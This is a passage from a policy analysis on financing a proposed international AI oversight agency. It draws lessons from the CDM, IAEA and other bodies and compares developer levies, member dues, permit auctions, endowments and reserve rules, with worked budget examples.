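The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) did judge the projects that funded it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, projects in developing countries could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own targets. An executive board answerable to the treaty's members approved the projects and issued the credits.

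The board's work was paid for by a charge of $0.10 on each of the first 15,000 credits a project received in a year and $0.20 on each one after that. A project that earned 500,000 credits a year therefore paid

(15,000 × $0.10) + (485,000 × $0.20) = $98,500 a year.

Income rose almost in proportion to the number of credits from large projects. The registration rules strengthened the incentive to approve them. A developer paid the first year's charge in advance, up to $350,000, and got back anything above $30,000 if the board turned the project down. Refusing the project in the example would have cost the mechanism $68,500 immediately, and $98,500 for each later year the project would have earned credits.

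For several years the mechanism collected far more than it spent, because European companies could use the credits in the EU's emissions market, and prices passed €20 in 2008. By the end of 2012 it had savings of more than $100 million. Then demand collapsed, because Europe's recession had reduced emissions and the EU restricted which credits it would accept. The price fell below €1, and many developers stopped asking for credits that were barely worth the cost of issuing them.

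The savings kept the mechanism running for years after the boom. In 2021 the treaty's members authorised the transfer of $30 million of the remaining savings to the mechanism's successor under the Paris Agreement, and neither the developers nor the buyers got their money back.

Critics argued that a body paid per credit had a reason to approve weak projects. The board did earn more when it issued more credits, but its behaviour is harder to interpret. Between 2008 and 2010 it suspended several of the large auditing firms that checked projects. In 2010 it held up credits for factories that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, after campaigners accused some of them of making extra gas in order to destroy it. Those factories had earned about half of all credits issued by then. The board later released the credits and tightened the rules.

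The board challenged its largest source of fees, which suggests that it cared about more than income. But by 2010 it had more money than it needed and could afford to lose those fees, so its strictness doesn't show how it would have treated the same factories if it had needed the fees to pay its staff. The auditors had a more obvious conflict of interest, because the developers chose and paid them.

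A designer can learn more from the surplus than from the argument about motives. The charge per credit stayed the same while the number of credits rose sharply. With a budget-first fee, the mechanism would have had much less to gain from issuing credits, but it would also have had smaller savings when the market collapsed.

### Nuclear inspections paid for by governments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. It does not charge the nuclear industry a fee. Its regular budget, roughly €400 million a year, comes almost entirely from *assessed contributions*, which member states must pay under an agreed scale. The scale is based on the UN's, which depends mainly on national income. The United States pays about a quarter of the budget.

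This makes the IAEA's budget elasticity zero. If the world built twice as many reactors, the agency's income would stay the same until its members agreed to pay more. The agency also loses no income when an inspector shuts down a suspicious project.

Getting members to pay more is difficult. A board of 35 countries proposes the budget, and a yearly conference of all members can only approve it or send it back with recommendations. Both bodies need a two-thirds majority, so slightly more than a third of the countries voting in either body can block an increase.

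From the mid-1980s until 2003, the main contributors held the IAEA's regular budget to zero real growth, so it rose only with prices. The inspectors' work grew a great deal in those years. After the 1991 Gulf War, they uncovered and dismantled Iraq's secret weapons programme. They also began inspections in newly independent former Soviet republics and checked that South Africa had given up its bombs. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a new type of agreement that gave inspectors wider access in the countries that accepted it.

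Even steady growth in workload adds up under such a policy. If an agency's workload grows by 3% a year while its real budget stays flat, after 18 years it has 41% less money for each unit of work.

Governments adopted the policy because international bodies have no competitors and no voters, and a fixed budget is one of the few ways to make them look for savings. The IAEA did find some, for example by using cameras and seals instead of making more visits. But setting the same limit for every agency ignores which ones have new work. In 2003 the IAEA's members accepted this and agreed to a real increase, mostly for inspections.

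Voluntary contributions have filled part of the gap. When the IAEA began monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, at a cost of about €9 million a year, it relied at first largely on extra money from governments that wanted the monitoring done. The work went ahead, but states that contribute voluntarily can choose what to fund and when to stop.

### Late payment and frozen budgets

A state can put pressure on an international body by paying late, even if it doesn't vote against the budget. Since the 1980s, the United States has paid much of what it owes to international organisations towards the end of the year because of how Congress times the funding. This can leave the IAEA about €100 million short for most of the year. Its working capital fund holds about €15 million, enough for two weeks.

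An approved budget therefore only gives an agency permission to spend. If an agency with a €400 million budget has received only €300 million by the autumn, it has to delay hiring and purchases, even though its members have approved them and will probably pay in the end.

Some states can't pay even when they want to. Russia has tried to settle its overdue contributions to the North Atlantic Salmon Conservation Organization (NASCO), but new British sanctions stopped the transfer, according to NASCO's *Report of the April Inter Sessional Meeting* (2026). NASCO has been looking into a payment in euros through a bank that is not under sanctions, and its members have had to discuss revising the budget for 2026 and later years. An agency that depends on contributions from rival powers should expect this problem and arrange more than one way to receive money.

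The usual penalty for not paying is the loss of a vote, which the UN imposed on Lebanon in 2023. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) describes a milder approach. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying its membership fee to CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN temporarily suspended the fee, and Greece stayed a member. A body can absorb the lost income only if it has reserves, or if the state pays a small part of the budget.

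Taking away a vote works best on small and medium-sized states. A large contributor gets most of its influence from its money, so threatening to withhold it may be worth more than a vote. Other penalties can hurt more. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, stops giving technical assistance to members that don't pay.

States can also agree to keep a budget small, and the effect builds up slowly. UN Tourism proposed a budget for 2026 that was 8% lower in real terms than the one approved for 2009, even with some extra income included. A freeze in cash terms, known as *zero nominal growth*, is harsher than zero real growth because inflation erodes the budget, as it does a fixed cap. Nobody has to vote for a cut or say which work should stop.

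Agencies with frozen budgets tend to look for voluntary money. The World Health Organization gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions, and the International Organization for Migration gets 95%. Curl notes that some observers suspect the World Health Organization was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. That is hard to prove, since the agency also needed China's cooperation to get information about the outbreak. But people have the same worry about regulators and the firms that pay them.

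### Industry money or government goodwill

The four bodies differ most in who can hurt them by not paying.

| Body | Budget elasticity | Exposure to late or withheld payments | Who decides on a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | About 0.2 for patent applications within a two-year budget | Very low, since states' dues are under 4% of income | Member states, who keep most of it in WIPO's reserves |
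| Oil spill funds | About 0 | Low for money, higher for missing reports | The assembly, though money left over from large spills goes back to the companies |
| CDM | Close to 1 for income, lower for spending while it saved the excess | Low from states, but very high when the carbon market collapsed | The treaty's members |
| IAEA | 0 | High, since one state pays about a quarter | Member states, who normally get it back |

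WIPO relies mainly on patent fees, and the IAEA relies mainly on dues from member states. If the United States withheld its dues for a year, WIPO could cover the loss from a few days' patent fees, while the IAEA would lose about a quarter of its regular budget. But a 10% fall in patent applications would cost WIPO about CHF 72 million over two years, whereas a 10% fall in nuclear power would cost the IAEA nothing.

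A body that takes no money from industry therefore depends more on the goodwill of its member states. Those states may not be neutral, since the ones with the largest industries often pay the largest contributions. A government that wants to protect its nuclear companies can oppose a larger inspection budget and say it is saving taxpayers' money. Funding can also be more concentrated in a single payer than it is at a fee-funded body. The United States pays about twice as large a share at the IAEA as Washington Mutual paid at the OTS.

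Governments still have influence over bodies funded by fees. They vote on WIPO's budget and fees, and they send the oil funds the reports that the bills are based on. But stopping a fee usually requires a majority in an assembly or a change in national law, whereas a government can delay its own contribution without anyone's approval.

The oil spill funds come closest to avoiding both problems. The assembly fixes the total, so the funds gain nothing from a larger oil trade. The companies pay directly, so a government can't easily cut off the money. Each government still has to report how much oil its companies receive and make them pay. It has good reason to do both as long as it might need compensation for a spill on its own coast. Many governments would see a regulator's inspections as a burden, so the regulator would have to offer something else they were afraid to lose.

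## Choose safeguards for an international AI agency

Unlike the oil spill funds, an AI agency would ask governments to accept inspections, and any fee on the leading AI developers would fall mostly on a few companies in the United States and China. Governments and companies have begun to discuss such an agency but have hardly discussed how to pay for it.

### Where the proposals stand

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" for AI. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is the full text, contains nothing about funding. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but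 as of September 22 the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

Besides not signing, the United States opposed new international governance structures for AI at the UN Security Council that month, while Britain backed global standards (Pandey, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*).

The call resembles Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global AI body, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI models more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI have also suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI, according to *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026). But taxes go to governments, so an agency would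 get that money only if governments passed it on.

Britain plans to seek a global agreement on AI when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister sees Britain as an "honest broker" between the EU, the United States and China. On November 30 his office named the plan the Manchester Compact. Its announced subjects, which don't include funding, are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

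Some of the countries missing from the September call joined a vaguer agreement in November. Nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), along with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised common methods for evaluating models and agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. The declaration has no funding terms either.

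Industry leaders have made more specific funding proposals, though mainly for a national regulator. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this proposal with Amodei's preference for a federal agency that could block a model's release, and with a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for a US-led international forum that would certify countries. By September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body similar to FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

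An international agency's funding depends largely on whether it certifies countries or inspects companies. If it only checked that each country had a competent regulator, its workload would depend on the number of countries, and it would make sense for governments to pay. National regulators would then have to handle the industry's money. If the agency tested models itself, it would need far more staff and could reasonably charge developers.

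The first agreement could also be much smaller than the one proposed in the September call. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI research. If the two countries set up a joint inspectorate and split the cost equally, either could cut off half of the inspectorate's funding.

### What an agency might cost

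Curl's 2024 primer remains a useful starting point because it estimates the yearly cost of six functions an agency might perform. It also compares the budgets of 20 international organisations.

| Function | Estimated yearly cost | What the money would mostly buy |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | Experts' time and frequent reports |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million | Negotiation and shared standards |
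| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | Inspectors and tests |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | Specialists in many sectors |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Computing power and researchers |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1 billion to $10 billion | Access to models, and sometimes internet connections |

Each range spans a factor of ten, so the table is little help in setting a budget, but it does show how much the cost depends on the agency's job. In an industry with $100 billion in sales, a levy of 0.2% would pay for a $200 million inspectorate, while a $5 billion research programme would need a levy of 5%. Governments that want both should probably fund them separately, or the research would dominate arguments about the fee.

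The estimates are also two years old. Curl's model for scientific reports is the UN's climate panel, which reports every five to seven years, relies on volunteer experts and has a budget of about $10 million a year. Curl expects an AI panel to need a larger budget because it would have to report more often and pay its experts.

Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle to enforcement. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply of AI hardware, and they have little reason to hand control to an international body when they can write export rules themselves. That is a fair objection to the whole project, but an agency that overcame it could still fail if it depended on the wrong payers for its funding.

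Curl offers five principles for funding:

1. Members' dues should reflect what they get from the agency. The International Maritime Organization, for example, bases dues on the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization on each country's share of trade.
2. Members that can't pay should get some flexibility, but the agency needs penalties for those that simply don't.
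3. The agency should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped.
4. It should have formal rules for gifts that come with conditions.
5. It should earn some of its own income, for instance by charging for audits.

The third principle matters most for a regulator, because an AI agency will sometimes have to make decisions that anger a donor. For the fourth, drafters could copy the practical details Curl takes from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, who suggests requiring a minimum number of donors for each project, limiting any donor's share and listing in advance which conditions are acceptable.

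Basing dues on benefits is harder for a regulator than for a trade body. A country with many AI companies benefits from the industry, but not necessarily from inspections of it. Its government might see higher dues as paying extra to be restrained. Basing dues on the size of each country's AI industry would be fair in that countries with large industries create most of the agency's work, but it would also give them most of the financial power over the agency.

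Charging for audits would raise little. In Curl's example, about 45 companies each pay roughly $200,000, for a total of around $9 million a year, which Curl rounds up to $10 million. Raising $200 million in equal shares would require $4.4 million from each company, twice what a listed American company spends on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial reporting. The largest developers could easily afford this, but it could keep smaller ones out.

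None of the five principles covers the agency's stake in the industry's growth. An agency could follow all of them and still charge a fixed percentage of AI sales. The later proposals don't deal with this either, though Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* addresses a related conflict of interest. It compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies that were paid by the customers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. It would separate the writing of safety specifications from testing, and fund the specifications only with money from outside the industry. Companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

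### Which devices work without a legislature

| Device | What it needs | Verdict for an international agency |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-first fee | An outside body to approve the total, and bills that companies must pay | Works with substitutes: an assembly and national laws |
| Payment into a treasury | A treasury with its own tax revenue, and a legislature to release the money | Fails, though a custodian can do part of the job |
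| Cap | A limit the agency can't change | Survives, written into the treaty |
| Multi-year budget | An approval that lasts | Survives, but members can still pay late |
| Reserve | A right to keep money, and a safe place to keep it | Survives, and matters more than at home |
| Separate fee-setting | A body with nothing to gain from the fee | Works with a substitute: an independent panel |

A budget-first fee is the easiest of the stronger safeguards to keep, since an assembly of member states can approve a total budget and the agency can divide it by the forecast fee base to set the rate. But the agency can't make a company pay, so each member would have to pass a law that makes the fee an enforceable debt. The treaty should require this before a country's membership takes effect, because a government has much less reason to pass the law once it has a vote.

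The budget's independence then depends on the assembly's voting rule. If votes were allocated by payment, the two countries with the largest developers might control the budget. Curl would separate votes from dues, citing CERN, where every member has one vote regardless of what it pays. The United States and China may refuse to join on those terms. A compromise could let large payers block a budget increase but not the renewal of the existing budget.

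Paying fees into a treasury doesn't work for an international agency because it has no treasury. A development bank could hold the fees and release only the approved amount each quarter, which would stop the agency from spending a windfall. But the bank couldn't use taxes to cover a shortfall. Members could promise to make up deficits, as they do in the patent treaty, but the agency would be asking for the money in the same years that some members were refusing to pay.

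A cap may be safer in a treaty than in a national law. Congress cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cap by almost half in a single budget bill, while amending a treaty can take years. The delay protects the agency against a sudden cut but also makes a mistake hard to correct. The treaty should therefore index the cap to inflation and let the assembly change it by a large majority, without new ratification.

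A budget fixed for three years would spare the agency a yearly fight over its total. It would also make it harder for a government to punish an unwelcome inspection through the budget, since the next vote could be two years away. A fixed budget doesn't help if the government stops paying, so the agency also needs a reserve. This reserve needs to be bigger than a national regulator's because nobody else will cover the gap. The agency should also hold the money in more than one country and currency, because sanctions have caused trouble with Russia's payments to the salmon organisation.

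Under separate fee-setting, an independent panel could estimate the agency's workload and recommend a total. Independent members would be hard to find, because most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, or used to. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, and that people still worry about board members' interests shifting over time. Panel members should at least have to sell any shares in AI developers and wait a few years before working for one. The pool of candidates would be small, which is a reason to include auditors and former regulators, who need only understand the budget.

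### Where the money could come from

The agency could charge developers directly, let governments collect the money, ask members for dues, auction permits or draw on an endowment. Each method must work with few payers, most of them in two countries, and an industry that can double in size in a year.

| Source | Few payers | Payers in two countries | Fast-growing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct levy on developers | One refusal can outrun the reserve | Either government can forbid payment | Safe if the rate falls as the base grows |
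| Collection by states | The agency has more help with collection | Either government can hold back its companies' money | Safe for the agency, but states may keep the excess |
| Assessed contributions | Many states share the cost | Depends on the scale | No link, but the budget may fall behind the work |
| Permit auction | A few bidders can keep prices low | Each government may prefer its own auction | Income can soar or collapse |
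| Endowment | No hold after the gift, unless the agency hopes for another | No hold after the gift | No link, unless the fund owns AI shares |

#### Charging developers directly

Under a direct levy, the agency would bill companies itself, as the oil spill funds do. The money would not pass through governments, so a government could stop it only by a deliberate act, such as ordering companies not to pay.

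Members could charge the levy on sales to customers in their own countries, wherever the developer is based, much as the EU bases its platform fee on users in the EU. An American developer would then have to pay to sell in Germany or Canada, even if the United States never joined. The September signatories could start on this basis.

The agency would be expensive for its first members. Suppose their markets made up $30 billion of the $100 billion in worldwide AI sales. Raising $200 million would take a levy of 0.67% on those sales, compared with 0.2% if every country joined. Developers would probably pass some of the levy on to customers in the member countries. The agency would do better to start with a budget of about $60 million and expand as countries joined.

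The choice of fee base matters for collection. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists charges that American governments could impose, including ones on AI revenue, tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), advanced chips and the electricity that data centres use. He discusses them as taxes, but an agency could use many of the same bases. Each would distribute the cost differently:

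- Revenue is easy to understand, but a company that sells AI as part of office software or cloud computing can argue about how much of the price is for AI. A developer that gives its model away might owe nothing, even though the agency has to test the model.
- Tokens show how much people use a model, but a charge per token weighs most heavily on cheap models.
- Chips are easier to count because few companies make them. For the same reason, the agency would depend on even fewer payers.
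- Electricity use is easy to meter, but a data centre may be doing ordinary computing as well as AI.

If the agency's budget is set first and fees are then set to cover it, the choice of fee base affects who pays and how reliably, but not how much the agency gets. Revenue from customers in member countries seems the best base to start with, combined with a minimum fee for developers of powerful free models.

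#### Letting states collect

Member governments could collect the fees from developers and pass the money to the agency. Governments have tax offices and can inspect accounts, so companies would find it harder to understate their sales. But each government would hold all the fees from its own companies. If American developers paid 70% of the fees, the US government could delay $140 million of a $200 million budget without passing a law or persuading any other member.

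A government could also profit from the industry's growth if it charged its developers a fixed 0.2%, owed the agency only a fixed sum, and kept the difference, as Texas does with its securities fees. A treaty that relies on governments to collect the fees should require them to charge the agency's rate and return any excess to the companies.

#### Asking members for dues

With assessed contributions, the agency's income does not depend on industry growth at all. It also depends less on a few companies, because even countries with no AI developers pay something.

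The share of the budget that comes from the two largest AI powers depends on how dues are set. If dues were based on national income, the United States might pay about a quarter of the budget, as it does at the nuclear agency. That would be $50 million of a $200 million budget, which a $60 million reserve could cover. If dues were based on each country's share of AI sales by its own developers, the United States would owe $140 million in the earlier example.

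National income is the safer basis for setting countries' contributions to the agency, though many poorer countries would object to paying for inspections of rich countries' companies. Governments that pay out of taxes are also likely to resist increases. The International Atomic Energy Agency went about 18 years without real growth in its regular budget, and an AI agency's work could change more in two years than the nuclear agency's did in that whole period.

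#### Selling permits

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a system modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would limit the total computing power available for high-risk training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Auctioning the permits would raise money, some of which could pay for auditors and testing in countries that lack them.

Permits would be *risk-weighted*, so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer of them for the same amount of computing. For example, if a training run normally requires 100 permits and an independent evaluation lowers the developer's multiplier from 1 to 0.8, the developer would need only 80. This reduction would give developers a financial reason to invest in safety, which an ordinary fee on revenue does not.

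The same feature would be awkward for an agency that depended on auction revenue. If every developer improved its safeguards and needed 20% fewer permits, demand and the permit price would fall, and the agency would lose income because the industry had become safer.

The agency would also have a financial interest in the size of the limit. Suppose it sells 1,000 permits for $200,000 each and raises $200 million. If it sells 10% more permits and the price falls by 5%, it raises $209 million. If the price falls by 20%, it raises only $176 million. So the agency might have a financial reason to loosen the limit or to tighten it, depending on developers' demand for permits, and either reason would have little to do with safety.

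A budget ceiling would solve part of this. The auction money could go to a custodian, which would pay the agency its approved budget and send the rest to the auditing work Christoph has in mind. The countries receiving the rest would then have an interest in high auction income, so they should get fixed grants too. The agency would still need another source of money for years when prices collapsed, as they did in the early European carbon market and later for the Kyoto credits.

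A market with only a handful of large bidders might not produce a meaningful price. Developers could also split a training run into pieces to stay below the threshold, a problem Christoph acknowledges. Permits may be a good way to limit dangerous training, but they are a poor source of funding for the agency that sets the limit.

#### Living on an endowment

An endowment would free the agency from relying on yearly payments. At a return of 4% after costs, a budget of $200 million a year would require a $5 billion fund. That ignores inflation, which would require a larger fund or a smaller budget.

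*An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter to two authors at the Anthropic Institute, comes closest to proposing this. It suggests that Anthropic give about $1 billion to start a verification agency. The money would stay in escrow until a set number of other contributors joined, so that Anthropic wouldn't be the only company paying. The proposal comes from an outsider and is not an Anthropic plan.

A $1 billion fund would earn $40 million a year at 4%, or it could cover an agency's $200 million annual budget for five years before running out. If a rule also limited each donor to 20% of the fund, a $1 billion gift would require $4 billion from other donors. The resulting $5 billion would earn $200 million a year at the same rate, enough to cover the budget.

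An outright gift gives the donor less influence than a yearly payment does, because the donor can't threaten to withdraw it. The agency may still hope for a second gift, particularly if the first will run out. Its investments could also give it a stake in the industry's growth, even if it charges no fees. If 30% of a $1 billion fund were in shares of AI companies and those shares doubled, the fund would gain $300 million. The agency should therefore hold government bonds and sell any shares that a donor gives it.

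The letter's other idea is less convincing. Frontier developers would have to contribute to be recognized as legitimate, and the letter lists "a hand in writing the rules" among the rewards for paying. This spreads the cost but gives the payers influence over the standards. An agency that relied on such contributions would also lose income whenever it withdrew recognition from a reckless developer.

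#### A combination

No single funding source passes all three tests. The best combination is probably a budget-first levy on developers for testing and inspections, dues from member states for writing standards, and a one-time gift for the opening reserve. The levy would pay for testing and inspections, which are the expensive part, and the dues would keep companies' money out of the standards, as the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends for the United States.

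Governments would still need a reason to enforce the levy. The agency could offer test results on new models, help in an emergency and a certificate that lets developers sell in all member countries, but only to countries that pay. Access to advanced chips would be a stronger incentive. Curl names Japan, the Netherlands and the United States as the countries that dominate AI hardware. Japan and the Netherlands signed the Paris Declaration, but the United States did not.

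### One design in numbers

In this illustrative example, an agency has a budget of $200 million a year, fixed for three years, and starts with a reserve of $60 million. Its fee base is developers' AI revenue, which it expects to double every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast fee base | $100 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Income from a fixed 0.2% levy | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million |
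| Budget-first rate | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Income at the budget-first rate | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

With the fixed levy, the agency would collect $800 million more than its budget over the three years. It would have to save the money, give it back or find a use for it, and everyone involved would have a stake in the choice. The budget-first rate would avoid this surplus, and developers' fees per dollar of sales would fall by three-quarters.

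AI revenue is growing fast enough to make this example plausible. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at about $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. The example's $100 billion base is about five times that 2025 figure. Whether the industry has already passed $100 billion depends on what counts as AI revenue. Counting only payments for access to models would give a much lower total than counting all the cloud computing and software that use them. The treaty has to define AI revenue before anyone can calculate a rate.

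#### When the forecast is wrong

Forecasts for an industry like this will often be badly wrong. Suppose that revenue in year 2 grows by 40% instead of doubling, to $140 billion. The rate is 0.1%, so the agency collects $140 million and takes the missing $60 million from its reserve. For year 3 it lowers its forecast from $400 billion to $260 billion and sets a rate that will also refill the reserve:

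($200 million budget + $60 million for the reserve) ÷ $260 billion = 0.1%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fee base | $100 billion | $140 billion | $260 billion |
| Rate | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Collected | $200 million | $140 million | $260 million |
| Spent | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Reserve at year end | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |

The agency gets through the bad year without cutting anything, and developers pay the same rate in year 3 as in year 2. But the agency starts year 3 with no reserve, so a second shock that spring would hurt it. The assembly could reduce this risk by letting the agency recalculate the rate every six months.

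The result would be the same if the agency had caused the shortfall itself, for example by making developers delay dangerous models. The agency would lose $60 million in year 2 and recover it in year 3. With the fixed levy, the same decision would have cut its year 2 income from $400 million to $280 million, and it would never have recovered the $120 million. This is the main reason to prefer the budget-first rate for an agency that may have to slow the industry.

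#### When the largest payer refuses

The reserve cannot cover every shortfall. Suppose a developer with 35% of the fee base refuses to pay in year 1, or its government forbids it to. The agency collects $130 million instead of $200 million. Its reserve covers $60 million of the $70 million gap, and it has to delay hiring or inspections to save the other $10 million.

If the developer kept refusing in year 2 and its share stayed the same, the others would have $130 billion of the forecast $200 billion in revenue. To fund the budget and refill the reserve, the agency would have to charge them

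($200 million + $60 million) ÷ $130 billion = 0.2%.

They would pay the same rate as in year 1, but twice the 0.1% they had expected. Growth would therefore help the agency survive a boycott, which gives the agency a small reason to welcome growth even with a budget-first fee. A larger reserve would weaken that reason.

A reserve of $70 million would close the gap in this example, but two large developers might share a home government. If they had 60% of the base between them and stopped paying for a year, the gap would be $120 million. Holding that much for years at a time would be expensive and would tempt members to spend it. There are cheaper ways to limit the damage:

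- If the agency billed every quarter and could reset the rate after six months, the developer with 35% of the base would cost it $35 million before the others' rate went up. For the second half of the year, that rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.31%.
- If member states paid $40 million for the writing of standards, developers would owe only $160 million. The same refusal would then cost $56 million, slightly less than the reserve. But if the developer's government owed a quarter of the states' dues and withheld those as well, the gap would be $66 million.
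- If the treaty limited any developer to 20% of the levy, a refusal would cost $40 million. The largest developer would then pay an effective rate of about 0.11% and the others about 0.25%, which smaller companies would resent.

Quarterly billing and the states' share look better than the 20% limit, because they don't favour the largest company. But all three protect the agency only temporarily when a company stops paying. If a major developer and its government refuse permanently, the remaining members have to decide whether to pay more for an agency that can no longer inspect one of the companies they most wanted inspected. They could keep that company out of their markets, which might persuade it to pay, but that is a trade decision outside the scope of a fee formula.

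### Checks for a draft treaty

A negotiator can test a draft by working out who would gain or lose money in a good year, a deadlock and an emergency.

If the agency can keep the surplus from good years without limit, it has a stake in the industry's growth, and so do its members if they can divide the surplus among themselves. The draft should cap the reserve at a set number of weeks of spending and use anything above the cap to lower the next year's rate. In the example, $60 million is about 16 weeks of spending. The draft should also state who checks the balance and what happens to the reserve if the agency closes, since members that expected to share it would have a reason to close the agency.

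The draft also needs a rule for years when the assembly can't agree on a budget. The old budget should continue, adjusted for inflation, so a country that wants a smaller agency gains nothing by blocking a decision. The fee rate must still be recalculated to raise only the budgeted amount. If the agency kept charging 0.2% after the fee base doubled, it would collect $400 million for a $200 million budget. The US Securities and Exchange Commission collects too much in a similar way when Congress is late in approving its budget.

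The rule for emergency increases is the hardest to write because the agency might need the money to investigate a company from a powerful member state. If an increase required a two-thirds vote, that state and its allies might be able to block it. It would be better to let the independent panel approve extra spending for 90 days. The spending would then continue for up to a year unless two-thirds of the assembly voted to stop it.

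The panel should base its decision on an event, such as a serious accident or a model crossing one of the capability thresholds in the September call. The agency's staff shouldn't have the final say on whether a model has crossed a threshold, since they would be deciding their own budget. Capabilities also tend to improve as the industry grows, so a treaty that permanently raised the agency's budget at each threshold would again tie its funding to the industry's growth.

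Once an increase is approved, the agency still has to find the cash. A 30% increase on a $200 million budget is $60 million, the whole reserve in the example, and the agency might need that reserve if the company under investigation stopped paying. The draft could let the agency borrow the money from the host country, as the patent treaty allows when working capital runs short, and repay it through a supplementary levy. On a base of $200 billion, the levy would add 0.03 percentage points to the rate for a year.
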